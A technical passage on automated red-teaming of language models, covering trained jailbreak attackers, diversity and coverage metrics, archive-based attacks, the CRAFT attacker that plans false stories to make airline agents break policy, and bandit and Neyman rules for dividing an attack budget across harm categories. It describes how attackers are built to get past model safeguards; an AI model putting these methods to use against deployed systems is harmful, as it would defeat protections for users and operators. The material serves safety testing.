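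Many other methods refine a single prompt over repeated tries. Hu and colleagues compared this approach with mass sampling on HarmBench, a list of 200 harmful requests, using the same attacker model and number of attacker queries for both. Mass sampling achieved 92% of the goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model. PAIR, the refinement algorithm that Feffer and colleagues used in their experiment on briefs, achieved 28%. Both figures are best-of-k rates.

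A second version of Jailbreak-Zero trains the attacker on its own results. For each category, it pairs proposals that scored five out of five with proposals that scored three or lower, and adjusts the attacker to produce more of the first kind. The default is 2,000 pairs per category.

### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

Such an attacker could reach a high success rate by repeating one theme, so Hu and colleagues also score each set of attacks on three other measures.

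Coverage is the share of policy categories in which more than 10% of proposals succeed:

coverage = (1/P) × Σ 1(ASRₚ > 10%)

Here P is the number of categories, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Near-copies don't count as separate successes, so the team compares the pairs of adjacent words in each new success with those in earlier ones and discards the new one if the overlap reaches a third.

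Diversity is the average number of topics per category among up to 1,000 successful attacks. An embedding model turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups attacks with similar numbers. Each cluster counts as one topic, and so does each attack that fits no cluster.

Fidelity measures how much the attacks resemble real users' messages. The team trained a small language model on real messages and used it to calculate perplexity (PPL), which is higher the less predictable a text is to the model:

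fidelity = average over categories of (PPL of real messages / PPL of attacks)

At a fidelity of 0.5, the attacks have about twice the perplexity of real messages.

The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with Google's Gemma 3 27B as the attacker and Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Attacker | Categories covered, of 14 | Average ASR | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 (64.3%) | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
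| Untrained, told to change topic after successes | 8 | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| Trained on a uniform sample of successes | 13 (92.9%) | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained on deduplicated successes | 12 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained on deduplicated successes and for realistic wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Uniform training made the attacker much more successful, but its attacks became less varied and less like real messages. To increase variety, the team deduplicated the attacks. Starting from 5,000 pairs per category, they repeatedly found the two most similar successful attacks and removed one, until 2,000 pairs were left. This nearly doubled diversity, but the attacker lost one category and about four percentage points of ASR.

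The attacker in the last row beats the untrained one on every measure, so training can improve one measure without worsening another. But no trained attacker is best on every measure, so a team still has to choose between them. A team that wants training examples for a safer model would probably choose the attacker in the fourth row, and one estimating how a live product behaves would choose the attacker in the fifth.

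The absolute scores are less reliable than the comparisons. The number of topics depends on how close two attacks must be to share a cluster, which the team set by hand, but the attacker trained on deduplicated data found more topics at every setting they tried. Fidelity scores are higher for predictable wording, which isn't quite the same as realistic wording. The real messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and a fraudster's messages may look quite different.

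### Low success rates from weak attackers

Hu and colleagues trained the attacker only on the nine categories that the untrained attacker had covered. They held back the other five (sex-related crimes, privacy, sexual content, elections and abuse of code-running tools), in which less than 10% of proposals had succeeded.

Training made the attacker two to four times as successful in both groups. Hu and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that four of the five held-back categories passed the 10% threshold, although the attacker had seen no successful attacks from any of them. The target model stayed the same throughout, so these categories had looked safe partly because the attacker was weak. Some of what it learned from violent crime or defamation also worked on privacy and elections.

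Success in the held-back categories fell again when the attacker was trained on more than about 3,000 pairs per category. The researchers attributed this to the attacker specialising in strategies that suited the nine categories it was trained on.

The choice of attacker model can matter just as much. With the same instructions, Gemma 3 27B achieved 96% of the HarmBench goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Vicuna 13B, an older, smaller model, achieved 30.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources.

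Errors by the judge, Llama Guard 3, might explain some of the increase. Llama Guard 3 both selected the training examples and scored the final attacks, so the attacker could have learned to draw harmless answers that it wrongly flags. People reviewed 140 prompts that had been scored as successful and confirmed 118 of them (84%), counting a prompt as successful if at least one of five answers was harmful. The paper doesn't give this figure separately for the held-back categories. Still, false alarms would have to make up at least half of the trained attacker's successes to account for a doubling of the success rate, far more than the 16% found in the review.

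So the company has reason to doubt its zero successes on weapons. Before it cuts attempts in that category, it could train an attacker on successful fraud and harassment attacks and test it on weapons. The pilot's 40 successes in those two categories are too few for this, so the company would first need to generate a few thousand successful attacks automatically.

### What the coverage measure leaves out

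Coverage records only whether each category is covered. In the company's pilot, only fraud would count, giving 25% coverage, because harassment is at exactly 10% and a category must exceed 10%. Coverage would stay at 25% even if the self-harm rate rose from 2% to 9%, or if 900 of 10,000 weapons attacks succeeded instead of none. The measure therefore leaves out rare failures, which may be the most harmful ones.

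Requiring all five answers to violate the policy hides even more violations. If each answer to a prompt independently violates the policy with probability q, the prompt passes with probability q⁵. If q were 60% for every prompt in a category, only 7.8% of the prompts would pass, so the category would count as uncovered even though most of the answers broke the policy.

Hu and colleagues adopted this strict rule because Llama Guard 3 is a less capable judge than the large commercial models, and requiring five verdicts does remove many false alarms. They also acknowledge that the right thresholds depend on how much risk a developer will accept. Coverage is a reasonable way to compare attackers across many categories, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of the target's safety. A team that reports it should also publish the number of successes and attempts in each category, including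 prompts that succeeded only once or twice in five.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

In reinforcement learning, the attacker generates attacks, receives a reward for each and changes to make high-reward attacks more likely. Let π(x) be the probability that it writes attack x, and r(x) the chance that x succeeds. An attacker rewarded only for success is trained to maximise

Σ π(x) r(x)

Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and a thousand others each work 80% of the time. Sending the first attack every time gives the highest average success rate, because using any of the others lowers it.

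Developers usually add a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the original model π₀. The best solution is then

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/λ)

With λ = 0.02, an advantage of ten percentage points multiplies an attack's relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. A larger λ preserves more variety but keeps the attacker closer to its original, less successful version.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in three training runs that rewarded only success. After 24 updates, the attacks on each request were only 61% to 63% as varied as the untrained attacker's, while their success rate was still rising. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), found that attacks resembling earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those resembling earlier failures, so each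 update pulled the attacker towards what had already worked. Retraining the target during the process delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. Halfway through, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against a retrained target and 50% against a fixed one.

### Training an attacker on stated goals

An early attempt to solve this problem came from OpenAI. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a language model produce thousands of specific goals, each with a criterion for deciding whether a response achieved it. They then trained the attacker to pursue whichever goal it was given, in a series of five tries. The reward for each try is a product:

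reward = success × similarity to a sample attack × difference from earlier tries × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first try and the difference term only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied together, an attacker that scores low on one of them loses most of its reward. The brevity term discourages the attacker from padding its attacks with irrelevant text to seem inventive. The full version of the method also removes the part of each attack's embedding that describes the goal before comparing tries, so the attacker earns the difference reward for changing its tactics.

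The researchers tested several versions against GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity in the table is the average distance in meaning between attacks.

| Attacker | Broke OpenAI's general content rules | Achieved the stated goal | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | not reported | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Also rewarded for novelty, an earlier method | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
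| Given goals and sample attacks, one try | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Given goals and rewarded for varied tries | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |

Stating goals and varying the attempts recovered a good part of the lost diversity but lowered the success rate by ten percentage points. However, the results were unstable. The earlier novelty method's success rate had a spread of 42 percentage points either side of its average, over only three runs.

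The low rates of achieving the stated goal are the most serious problem for policy-specific testing. A general content filter would count a hateful reply to a fraud attack as a success, which would inflate the fraud rate. The rates were low because the success term averaged the goal's own criterion with a score from OpenAI's general filter. An attack that satisfied only the filter still earned half the reward, and the attacker largely stopped pursuing the goals. Multiplying the two scores would have removed the half reward, but an attacker that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. Whatever reward a team uses for training, the judge that produces the final category rates should check the category's own rule.

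An attacker can also exploit novelty rewards by rewording a few strategies, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), which studies attacks hidden in text that an AI agent reads. To prevent this, *PIPETTE* keeps a running record of the strategies used so far and gives almost no novelty reward for repeating one. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a penalty for resembling earlier attacks slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack goal used in training but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, the penalty made training fail completely.

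All these remedies need a measure of similarity, and reasonable measures disagree. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, grouped the same 3,139 prompts in two ways. The first compared embeddings and gave groups that mostly kept to one topic. The second asked another model whether each prompt implied the other, then used a clustering method that links chains of neighbours, and gave a few large groups with mixed topics. A team that counted groups as kinds of failure would get a different total from each method. Their search also maintains separate groups of similar prompts to preserve variety, yet the best prompts still became less varied in every version they ran.

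### Archives of categories and styles

An archive keeps attacks varied by reserving a place for each type. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack.

In each round, the program picks a stored attack at random and chooses a cell for the new version, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the cell's category and then its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the one the cell's current attack produced. The program then stores whichever attack drew the more harmful answer in the cell.

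After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This is a best-of-k figure, because the program tried an average of 20 attacks per cell and kept only the best. It shows that some attack works for nearly every combination, but it can't be used to estimate how often fraud attacks succeed in general or to rank the categories.

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version that rewrote attacks only within their own cell, and it did worse. An attack that works for one kind of crime often needs only small changes to work for another. Hu and colleagues also found transfer between categories. These results are a reason to run automated attacks on all categories together instead of one at a time.

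A successor, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed rewriting model with attackers that learn. It combines Llama Guard's 14 categories with 11 attack styles, which gives 154 cells. It trains four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles, and periodically reassigns the styles according to what each attacker produces most. The reward multiplies the probabilities that the response is unsafe, that the response falls in the requested category, and that the attack uses the requested style, so an attacker that strays from the requested category or style earns little.

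On Llama 3.1 8B, the method filled 96% of the cells, compared with 40% for Rainbow Teaming. This gap overstates the newer method's advantage, because Wang and colleagues started Rainbow Teaming from raw benchmark prompts but gave their own attackers an improved set. The strongest competing method that started from the same improved set filled 74%, which is a fairer baseline.

Wang and colleagues also call the share of filled cells "coverage", but their measure differs from the one in Jailbreak-Zero. A single attack fills a cell, even if the judge rates it as probably unsuccessful. The total score across the grid implies an average unsafe probability of about 0.69 for attacks in the filled cells. Coverage of 96% therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the combinations produced a violation, and the two papers' coverage figures can't be compared.

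With the grid, the company could add its own categories and see at a glance which combinations haven't yet produced a successful attack. But the program searches only the categories and styles on the list, and one attack in a cell doesn't show how many different weaknesses the model has there.

### Attackers that know an agent's rules

Some policies govern what a system does as well as what it writes. For example, an airline's customer-service agent can change bookings and has to follow rules on who may cancel a ticket. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, an attacker the team built at IBM for systems of this kind.

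CRAFT divides the work among four modules, all language models. One reads the agent's policy and picks out the rules that would block a request. Another plans a deception, such as a false claim that would make the customer eligible. A third lists facts that the customer should avoid mentioning, and the fourth conducts the conversation for up to 30 turns.

To find test cases in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, the researchers took 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an existing test of customer-service agents, and ran each one with an agent that had no policy. They compared the agent's actions with the correct ones and checked the differences by hand, which left 20 tasks that involved a real violation. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action. If the agent gets confused and does nothing, the attack has failed, even though the agent has also failed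 its customer.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, over four conversations per task.

| Attacker | ASR per conversation | Tasks broken at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65% |
| Ordinary simulated customer | 42.5% | 60% |
| Well-known generic jailbreak | 35.0% | 50% |
| CRAFT without the policy-reading module | 55.0% | 75% |

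The generic jailbreak succeeded no more often than a customer's direct request. A company that tested its agent only with published jailbreaks would have measured half the success rate that a customer who knew the rules could achieve.

Twenty tasks are a small sample, and conversations on the same task tended to end the same way. The published rates imply a correlation of about 0.56 between outcomes on the same task, so the 80 conversations provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones. With this correlation taken into account, the 27.5-point gap between CRAFT and the ordinary customer has a 95% interval from roughly 3 to 52 points. Further evidence that CRAFT does better comes from the 25 pairings of attacker and agent models that Nakash and colleagues tried on these tasks. It beat the ordinary customer in 24 and tied in one.

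CRAFT's success depended heavily on the type of rule. In 30 retail cases, the agent had to verify a customer's identity before any sensitive action. CRAFT got GPT-4o to skip this step in only 2.5% of conversations, but got Qwen2.5, an open model, to skip it in 31.7%. It may be easier for an agent to enforce one clear check than to recognise a false story about a ticket.

CRAFT also had the complete policy, which a real attacker may not. Customers can read an airline's published ticket conditions but probably not a bank's internal fraud thresholds, so a bank might run the test both with and without the confidential rules. CRAFT doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, and all the models in the study are now old.

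Another reason ordinary simulated customers can make an agent look safe is that language models playing customers tend to be more cooperative than real people, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". *FraudBench* (2026) instead tests banking agents against several types of fraud. The agents have access to customer records, privileged tools and a large set of internal documents, so the test can reveal leaks of customer data that a chat-only test would miss.

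The bank's rule against personalised investment advice is simpler to test, because a judge can find any violation in the conversation. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) limits its tests to custom rules of this kind, and its attacker adapts after each reply until the target breaks the rule or the conversation reaches its maximum length. An agent that takes actions can break a rule without writing anything harmful. *PROBE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but breaks a rule on confirmation or disclosure along the way. If the company lets its chatbot issue refunds or change account details, its judge will have to check the log of those actions as well as the replies.

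## Dividing the budget by measured success rates

The company has 1,000 attempts left to divide among its four categories. Its pilot measured success rates of 30% for fraud, 10% for harassment, 2% for self-harm and 0% for weapons. If the company wants to find as many violations as possible, it should use nearly all of the remaining attempts on fraud. If it wants an accurate estimate of the chatbot's average failure rate, it should use about half of them on fraud. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below treat the pilot's rates as the true ones.

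### Finding the most violations

An attempt on fraud produces 0.3 violations on average, three times as many as an attempt on harassment. Using all 1,000 attempts on fraud should therefore find about 300 violations, while an equal split of 250 per category should find about 105. Dividing the attempts in proportion to the measured rates should find about 239, fewer than using them all on fraud, because each attempt moved from fraud to harassment finds 0.2 fewer violations on average.

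Statisticians call a strategy greedy if it always chooses the option with the best results so far. Greedy strategies work badly if the early results are misleading. If the pilot had made only ten attempts per category, fraud would have shown no successes about 3% of the time, even with a true success rate of 30%. If that happened and any other category had at least one success, that category's measured rate would stay above zero, and a greedy tester would never try fraud again.

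This is a case of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates and has to learn which is best while still paying for every pull. Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, give the usual measure of how well a rule does, called regret:

R(T) = Tμ* − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T]

Here T is the number of attempts, μ* is the true success rate of the best arm, and each X is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Regret is the number of successes lost by not choosing the best arm every time. For the company, an equal split has a regret of 300 − 105 = 195 violations.

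Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule that keeps exploring. With probability ε, the tester picks a category at random, and otherwise picks the one with the highest measured rate. If the leader never changes, it receives

N × (1 − ε + ε/K)

of the N attempts, where K is the number of categories. With ε = 0.1, fraud gets about 925 attempts and the others get 25 each, for about 280 violations. The weakness of this rule is that it explores blindly. It gives weapons as many random attempts as harassment, although the pilot makes harassment a much likelier source of violations.

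The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule gives more attempts to categories that the tester knows less about. Before each attempt, it calculates an index for every category and picks the highest:

UCBᵢ = p̂ᵢ + c √(ln n / nᵢ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the measured success rate in a category, nᵢ the number of attempts in that category, n the total number of attempts so far, and c a constant that the tester chooses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a category gets more attempts. With c = 2, the company would make about 829 further attempts on fraud, 104 on harassment, 39 on self-harm and 28 on weapons, and find about 260 violations. By then all four indexes would be close to 0.48. The index for fraud would combine a high success rate with a small bonus, while the index for weapons would come entirely from the bonus because its success rate would be zero.

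The result depends heavily on c. With c = √2, the value Ziakas and colleagues use, fraud would get about 956 attempts and harassment 44. Self-harm and weapons would get none, because their pilot attempts had already made their bonuses too small.

Thompson sampling explores by chance, in proportion to how uncertain the tester is. It represents the plausible success rates for each category with a beta distribution:

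pᵢ ~ Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

Before each attempt, the tester draws one random rate from each category's distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. As evidence accumulates, the tester explores categories with lower success rates less often. After a pilot of ten attempts per category, with three successes for fraud, one for harassment and none for the other two, fraud's draw would be lower than harassment's about 16% of the time and lower than weapons' about 5% of the time. After the company's pilot, fraud has a Beta(31, 71) distribution and harassment has Beta(11, 91), so fraud's draw would be lower than harassment's less than once in 1,000 times, and practically every attempt would go to fraud.

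With 100 pilot attempts per category and such large gaps between the rates, all these rules do far better than an equal split, and the choice between them matters much less. It matters more if the pilot is small or the rates are close. If the true rates were 30% for fraud and 25% for harassment, harassment would have the higher pilot rate about one time in five. A company that then spent all 1,000 attempts on harassment would find about 50 fewer violations than if it had spent them on fraud.

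All of these rules count thirty variations on one trick as thirty separate successes, so a company that wants to find new kinds of failure has to reward something else.

### Bandit rules on real models

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of bandit rules on harm categories. A team at NOVA University Lisbon built it to attack AI coding assistants in a competition run by Amazon. The upper level of its planner chose one of seven attack types, and the lower level chose one of ten categories of malicious code, such as worms, phishing or ransomware. Two of the attack types started from harmless prompts and didn't need a category.

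The team tested the planner in simulations before using it in the competition. To compare rules for choosing a category, it fixed the upper level to UCB and varied the lower level. It separately compared rules for choosing the attack type, with 200 evenly divided conversations to learn from and another 200 under each rule. The table shows the share of conversations that succeeded.

| Rule | Choosing a category, Llama 3.1 8B | Choosing an attack type, Llama 3.1 8B | Choosing an attack type, Amazon Nova Pro | Choosing an attack type, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 |
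|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 84% | 78% | 80% | 29% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.3) | 87.5% | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| UCB (c = 2) | 85% | 84% | 87.5% | 65.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 86.5% | 84% | 87% | 70.5% |

Horal and colleagues chose epsilon-greedy for categories because it had the highest success rate, but the evidence for that choice is weak. If each rule had 200 conversations, as in the team's other simulations, the 3.5-point gain over equal division is about one standard error, so it could easily arise by chance. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size would need about 1,560 conversations per rule.

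How the rules divided their attempts also suggests that they were partly following noise. Epsilon-greedy chose worms most often, in 24.2% of the conversations that had a category, and ransomware in 11.3%. Thompson sampling chose ransomware in 26.8% and worms in 10.5%. Both rules were used against the same model, so they can't both have found its weakest category. UCB divided its attempts almost equally, with every category between 8.7% and 11.6%.

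The planner had little data to learn from. The percentages for epsilon-greedy are consistent with a total of 124 conversations that used a category, and the planner learned about categories separately for each of the five attack types that used them. This leaves an average of two or three conversations for each combination of category and attack type. Equal division also already succeeded 84% of the time, which left little room for improvement. A bandit rule is more promising for the company's pilot, which has 100 attempts per category and success rates ranging from 0% to 30%.

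Choosing the attack type made a much larger difference on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, where even the smallest improvement, from 29% to 57%, was almost six standard errors. This is probably because some attack types worked far better than others on that model, whereas most worked well on Llama. A team that wants to collect violations on a limited budget may therefore gain more from finding the right attack for each category than from finding the right category.

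Ziakas and colleagues also used a bandit to choose how to attack. The bandit's arms were ten attack styles, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios, each with an attacker model trained for it. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the bandit to an untrained attacker raised success on the first attempt from 38.5% to 50.9%. With trained attackers, it raised success only from 55.8% to 58.7%, which is three more of the 104 harmful requests in the test.

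They suggest that the styles a bandit chooses most often can help diagnose the model's weaknesses. Their results call for caution, because the two bandit rules favoured different styles against the same model. Against GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used slang in 45.8% of attempts, while UCB used it in 7.3% and preferred historical scenarios. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71.3% of attempts and UCB in only 10.3%. Since a style's share of attempts depends on early luck and on the rule, a team should instead report the number of successes and attempts for each style.

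### When the judge misleads the rule

A bandit rule learns from the judge's verdicts, so it may concentrate attempts on a category where the judge raises many false alarms. For detecting malicious code, Horal and colleagues preferred a judge that caught 75% of it and was right about 88.2% of the responses it flagged to one that caught 98.8% but was right about only 62.5%. They wanted fewer false alarms because these would have steered the planner towards attacks that didn't work.

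In the competition's second tournament, the team's planner made 200 attacks on each of five defending models, using UCB to choose the attack type. It learned from the team's own judges, while the final results followed Amazon's annotation guidelines. Against three of the five defenders, the attack type it used most was not the most successful one. Against one of them, it made 111 attacks of a type that succeeded 25.2% of the time and only 69 of a type that succeeded 43.5% of the time. Differences between the team's judges and Amazon's guidelines could explain this, and so could unlucky early results.

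The team added its category planner for the third tournament, and its overall success rate fell from 34.93% to 12.29%. This drop is weak evidence of the planner's effect, because the defenders had become more resistant by then.

For the company, this means having people check a sample of the flagged responses in the category with the highest measured success rate before it commits hundreds more attempts there. Checking only fraud isn't enough if the judge misses most violations in another category, because the rule will then wrongly drop that category.

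### Starting from old success rates

A company that has tested an earlier version of its chatbot could use the success rates from that test instead of running a new pilot. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* measures how well this works, although it ranks attacks rather than policy categories. It measures the success rates of 30 published attacks on 50 harmful requests. It then tries the attacks on a different set of requests, in order of their past success, stopping after one success or five failures.

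Ordering attacks by their past success rates helped a great deal at first. On GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, the first attack succeeded for 36% of requests with this ordering and 5% with a random one. Within five attempts, an attack had succeeded for 77% and 19% of requests, respectively.

The ranking no longer held when the researchers put the Llama Guard classifier in front of the model. Success within five attempts fell from 77% to 19%. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best.

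Thompson sampling can combine old rates with new results. In this study, the starting distribution for an attack with past success rate p was

Beta(κp + 1, κ(1 − p) + 1), with κ = 5

The constant κ sets how many attempts the old rate counts as. With κ = 5, about a dozen new attempts outweigh the old rate. This method raised the success rate within five attempts against the filtered model from 19% to 25.4%. Adding a language model that read a description of each attack and judged which suited the request raised it to 34.6%. Trying attacks in a better order therefore recovered part of the loss, but much of the rest probably came from the filter blocking attacks that used to work.

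Exploration reduces the success rate when the old ranking is still right. Without added defences, Thompson sampling lowered success on the first attempt from 92% to 86.2% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59% to 49.8% on Gemma 4 26B. On GPT-5.2, it reached 40% without past rates and 43.2% with them, so enough new results can make up for most of the missing history.

Franco's tests of Claude models suggest that category rankings go out of date, as attack rankings do, since child safety went from the worst category to the eighth between two versions. The company could reasonably use old category rates with a small κ, so that they guide the first few attempts in a new round but have little effect on later ones.

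### Estimating the average failure rate

Suppose the company instead wants a single attack success rate for the whole policy, perhaps to compare this month's chatbot with last month's. It first gives each category a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The weights might be equal or match each category's share of real requests. The overall rate is the weighted average w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K, which the company estimates by replacing the true rates pᵢ with the measured ones.

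The variance of that estimate, which describes how much it would vary by chance from one test to another, is

V = Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If attempts in a category always succeed or always fail, one attempt is enough to measure its rate. A category near 50% takes the most attempts to measure because its outcomes are the hardest to predict.

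Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, derive the best division one attempt at a time. If a category already has nᵢ attempts, one more reduces the variance by

wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)]

The tester gives each new attempt to the category with the largest reduction. The reductions shrink as a category gets more attempts, so no other division of the same budget can do better. (The same procedure divides the seats in the US House of Representatives among the states, with population in place of wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).) After many attempts, the reductions are nearly equal across categories, which means that wᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ² is about the same for all of them. Solving for nᵢ gives

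nᵢ ∝ wᵢ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

This method is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. With equal weights, the square roots for the company's four categories are 0.458, 0.300, 0.140 and 0. The 1,000 attempts therefore divide into about 510 for fraud, 334 for harassment, 156 for self-harm and none for weapons.

Fraud gets the most attempts under this rule, as it does under the bandit rules, but only because all the rates are below 50%. If 90% of fraud attempts succeeded, the square root for fraud would be 0.300, the same as for harassment at 10%. Neyman allocation would then give fraud and harassment about 405 attempts each, while a greedy tester would still put all 1,000 into fraud.

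When the cost of an attempt varies by category, the rule makes category i's share of attempts proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/√cᵢ, where cᵢ is the cost of one attempt. If self-harm attempts cost four times as much as others because a clinician has to judge them, the ratio of self-harm attempts to other attempts is half what it would be at equal cost.

### The zero-variance trap

Neyman allocation gives weapons no further attempts because the pilot found no weapons violations. The formula requires the true success rate, but the company used the pilot's measured rate of zero. If the true rate were 2%, the pilot would still have found no violations about 13% of the time. The company would then underestimate its average failure rate by half a percentage point and never discover the mistake, because it would make no more weapons attempts.

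A simple remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each category before applying the formula:

smoothed rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the average of the beta distribution that Thompson sampling uses. It changes fraud from 30% to 30.4% and weapons from 0% to about 1%. The new division is about 443 attempts for fraud, 299 for harassment, 163 for self-harm and 95 for weapons. If the true rate for weapons were 2%, 95 attempts would have an 85% chance of revealing at least one violation.

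The table compares the rules. The last column gives the standard error of the average rate, in percentage points, if the company combines the pilot with the new attempts and weights the categories equally.

| Rule | Fraud | Harassment | Self-harm | Weapons | Expected violations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 105 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0.90 |
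| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 925 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 280 | 0.82 |
| UCB (c = 2) | 829 | 104 | 39 | 28 | 260 | 0.71 |
| Neyman | 510 | 334 | 156 | 0 | 190 | 0.63 |
| Neyman, smoothed rates | 443 | 299 | 163 | 95 | 166 | 0.66 |

The greedy plan finds the most violations but gives the least accurate average. Neyman allocation finds 110 fewer violations than the greedy plan, but an equal division would need about 635 extra attempts to match its accuracy. UCB finds more violations than equal division and gives a more accurate average, partly because fraud happens to have both the highest success rate and the least predictable outcomes, so extra attempts on fraud improve both results.

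Smoothing seems to make the estimate slightly worse, but only because the table is based on the assumption that the chatbot never fails on weapons. Checking that assumption is worth the difference of 0.03 percentage points.

The company can estimate the average well and still know little about an individual category. Suppose it wants the same relative error for every rate, so that a one-point error on a 2% rate counts as much as a 15-point error on a 30% rate. It should then allocate attempts in proportion to (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ. With the smoothed rates, fraud would get about 16 attempts, harassment 57, self-harm 228 and weapons 699. This nearly reverses the Neyman allocation, although both use the same pilot and aim for accurate estimates. The company therefore has to decide which number it wants to report before it can choose a rule. The 699 is also rough because the weapons rate comes entirely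 from the imaginary success.

### Experiments with small pilots

Three 2026 papers measure how much damage the zero-variance trap does and test ways to avoid it. They estimate how often a model gives wrong answers or misclassifies text. None of them involves red-teaming, but the statistical problem is the same if each attempt has an independent chance of success.

Morikawa and colleagues propose TS-Neyman, which applies the idea of Thompson sampling to Neyman allocation. For each group, it draws a plausible variance at random from a distribution based on the results so far. It then calculates how much one more observation would reduce the overall variance if the draw were correct, and samples from the group with the largest reduction. A group with few observations has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method still samples it occasionally even if it has shown no errors.

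They compared this with two "plug-in" rules, which treat the measured variances as the true ones. One sets the whole division after the pilot, and the other recalculates it after every observation. They first simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. In a second test, they estimated how often a classifier mislabelled online comments, which they grouped by the classifier's confidence. The table shows each rule's squared error divided by that of an ideal rule that uses the true variances, over budgets from 100 to 2,000 observations.

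| Rule | Simulated errors | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Plug-in, set once after the pilot | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in, recalculated each time | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |

Values slightly below 1 reflect chance in the simulations. Equal division was never far from the ideal, while the plug-in rules were sometimes dozens of times worse. On the online comments, the plug-in rules also got steadily worse relative to the ideal as the budget grew, as one would expect from the trap. If a group shows no errors in its first few observations, a plug-in rule stops sampling it, and the mistake remains however many observations the tester takes elsewhere. With 2,000 observations, the rule that recalculated each time took an average of 1,506 from the group with the least confident classifications, compared with 703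 for the ideal rule and 695 for TS-Neyman.

A slightly larger pilot can solve the problem for measurements on a continuous scale. In another of the team's simulations, five observations per group brought the plug-in rule within 2% of the ideal. Rare failures are harder, because a category with a 2% success rate will show no successes in five attempts about 90% of the time. The company's pilot of 100 attempts per category will probably record at least one success for self-harm, but it could easily record none for a category where one attempt in 200 succeeds.

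Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, describe the same problem in tests of language models on mathematics, science and programming questions. They treat each question as a separate group and ask it many times. If the pilot answers to a question are all wrong or all right, an unsmoothed Neyman rule typically gives that question only the one further attempt their design requires.

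They compared four rules across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, with budgets of 8 to 64 attempts per question. The table shows how much each rule reduced the variance of the average score compared with dividing the budget equally.

| Rule | 8 attempts per question | 64 attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman, unsmoothed | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Neyman, each question smoothed separately | 10.4% | 33.0% |
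| Neyman, smoothed with pooling across questions | 12.8% | 33.6% |
| Ideal rule that knows the true rates | 59.3% | 60.7% |

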